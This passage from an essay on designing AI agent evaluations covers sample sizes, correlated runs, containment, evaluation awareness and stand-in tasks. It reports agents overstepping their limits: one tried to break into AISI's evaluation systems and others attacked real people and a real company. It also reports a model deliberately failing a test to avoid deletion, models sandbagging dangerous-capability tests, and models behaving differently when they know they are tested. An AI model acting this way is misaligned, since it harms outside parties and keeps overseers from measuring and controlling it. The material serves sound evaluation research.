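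The limit on computing should be high enough that it doesn't decide the result. In Liu, Hou and colleagues' experiment, the agent made far more tool calls when it saw only whether its code had run than when it saw the full result. A limit of 30 calls per task would have hurt the agent more when it saw less, which would have exaggerated the value of seeing the full result. Testers can instead report success at several limits. If the score is still rising at the highest one, they can't use it to set an upper bound on what the agent can do.

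### How many worlds are enough

Suppose an agent fails in all 59 worlds that a tester draws independently. If its true success rate were 5%, this would happen with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the agent's success rate is below about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 299 failures and no successes. One success in 59 worlds would raise the limit to about 8%.

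By the same calculation, an agent that succeeds in all 59 worlds probably succeeds in at least 95% of worlds from that collection. But the tester cannot show that the agent would succeed in every world, as Can requires, without trying them all.

These limits apply only to the collection of worlds the tester drew from and to the agent with its particular prompts, tools and budget. Giving the model a better scaffold makes it a different agent, and the limits from the 59 failures don't apply to that agent.

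On the three-fault network, 59 failures in a row would be suspicious. A blind script would succeed about seven times on average, and its chance of never succeeding is only about 1 in 2,600. An agent that does so badly may be refusing the task or failing on purpose, or the simulator may be broken. A tester who wants to establish a low limit needs worlds that are harder to guess. With ten faults, for example, a blind script succeeds in only 1 of 1,024 worlds.

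Repeated runs in one world can't replace runs in new worlds. A script that changes components 1 and 3 will succeed in all 59 runs in the world it was written for and fail in every other world. If all runs in a world have the same result, 59 failures in one world count as a single failure, which is consistent with success in as many as 95% of worlds.

Most agents fall between this extreme and complete independence. Let w be the number of worlds, r the number of runs in each, and ρ (rho) the correlation between the results of two runs in the same world. For estimating the average success rate, a standard formula in statistics gives the equivalent number of independent worlds:

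**equivalent number = w × r ÷ (1 + (r − 1) × ρ)**

With ρ = 0 every run counts in full, and with ρ = 1 only the number of worlds matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro won one game from 20 of the 119 chess positions, two from 19 and all three from seven. These figures imply that ρ is about 0.37, so the model's 357 games provide about as much information as 206 games from separate positions. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how consistent an agent is within a world.

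### Containing the test

A test that rewards unforeseen strategies needs strong containment, because the tester can't list everything the agent might try. Unsolvable worlds increase the risk. AISI once accidentally set up a cyber task with no solution. The model kept looking for one, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems.

After agents acted against real people, AISI tightened internet access and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Before resuming, it began monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered their design. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes advice that three US agencies published in October 2026. The agencies recommend giving agents only the access a task requires, using machines that testers discard afterwards, and blocking all network connections except those on a short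 approved list. They also suggest placing decoys outside the permitted area to detect an agent that has left it.

The network example needs no internet access, so the tester can remove the connection. Generated names also need checking, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a similar accident that OpenAI disclosed. The article also recommends recording the configuration of every run, so that a tester who discovers a mistake months later can work out which results it affected.

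Telling an agent what is real doesn't make a test safe. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulations of the AISI incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. In Anthropic's reruns of other incidents, too, recognising the harm didn't reliably stop the model.

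### Agents that notice the test

An agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were tests. They measured the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best.

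A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that detection and changes in behaviour can diverge substantially. But some recent models do act on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts from an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic reports neither the size nor the direction of the effect.

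Models can lower their capability scores by failing deliberately or raise them by cheating. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the right answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models could lower their performance on dangerous-capability tests, whether instructed to or of their own accord. A score might also rise without cheating if an agent recognises a puzzle, expects something to be hidden, and checks the components more carefully than it would at work. Nobody seems to have measured that effect.

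Testers can measure some of these effects by telling the agent in half of the runs that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this in an environment designed to tempt agents to cheat. When the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one environment. The same method would work on the network, where the tester could compare how often the agent checks the components with and without the line. But an agent that already suspects a test may not change its behavior when told.

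The comparison conditions partly protect the results from test awareness, because an agent that recognises the test will probably do so in all of them. If awareness makes the agent more careful in every condition, the tester can still learn whether it needed the checks. The comparisons don't protect an estimate of the upper limit of a dangerous ability, because the agent could fail on purpose. The tester could detect a clumsy attempt if the agent scored well below a blind script, but an agent that deliberately guessed at random would look just like one that couldn't interpret the checks.

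### From stand-ins to real tasks

Testers may prefer a harmless stand-in, such as repairing a network, to a task that would require hazardous instructions. The stand-in can show whether an agent looks for hidden facts and acts on them, but not whether it has the specialist knowledge that the hazardous task requires. A low score doesn't rule out success on the hazardous task, because an agent with expert knowledge of that subject might need to discover less.

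A tester shouldn't assume that a good score on a simulated network predicts a good score elsewhere. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared how four safety benchmarks ranked the same 12 models. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.10, which is consistent with chance. These benchmarks measure different kinds of safe behaviour, so there was less reason to expect agreement than between two tests of sensing.

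In subjects where the real task is harmless, researchers could test whether agents' scores on a stand-in predict their performance on the real task. For example, they could compare scores on generated networks with how well the agents repair real office networks, and scores on imaginary organisms with how well they diagnose plant diseases. If the scores are predictive, there is some reason to trust a stand-in for a task that nobody should run. This is also a proposal, and a convincing result would require many agents and several subjects.

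A larger sample doesn't help with worlds that the designer failed to imagine. If the program that generates the networks always makes the checks truthful, no check will be wrong in any of the test worlds, whether there are 59 or 59,000. An agent could succeed in all of them and then trust a broken sensor in real use. Testers can reduce the problem by taking ideas from accidents, collecting the assumptions behind successful runs, as AGNI does, and having separate teams design different families of worlds. They can then prepare the agent on some families and test it on others.

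Such a test supports a much weaker claim because the sample size is now the number of families. If an agent handles all five unseen families, the 95% lower confidence limit on the share of families it can handle is only 0.05^(1/5), or about 55%. Even that figure assumes that the five are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, but nobody can randomly sample situations that no one has thought of.
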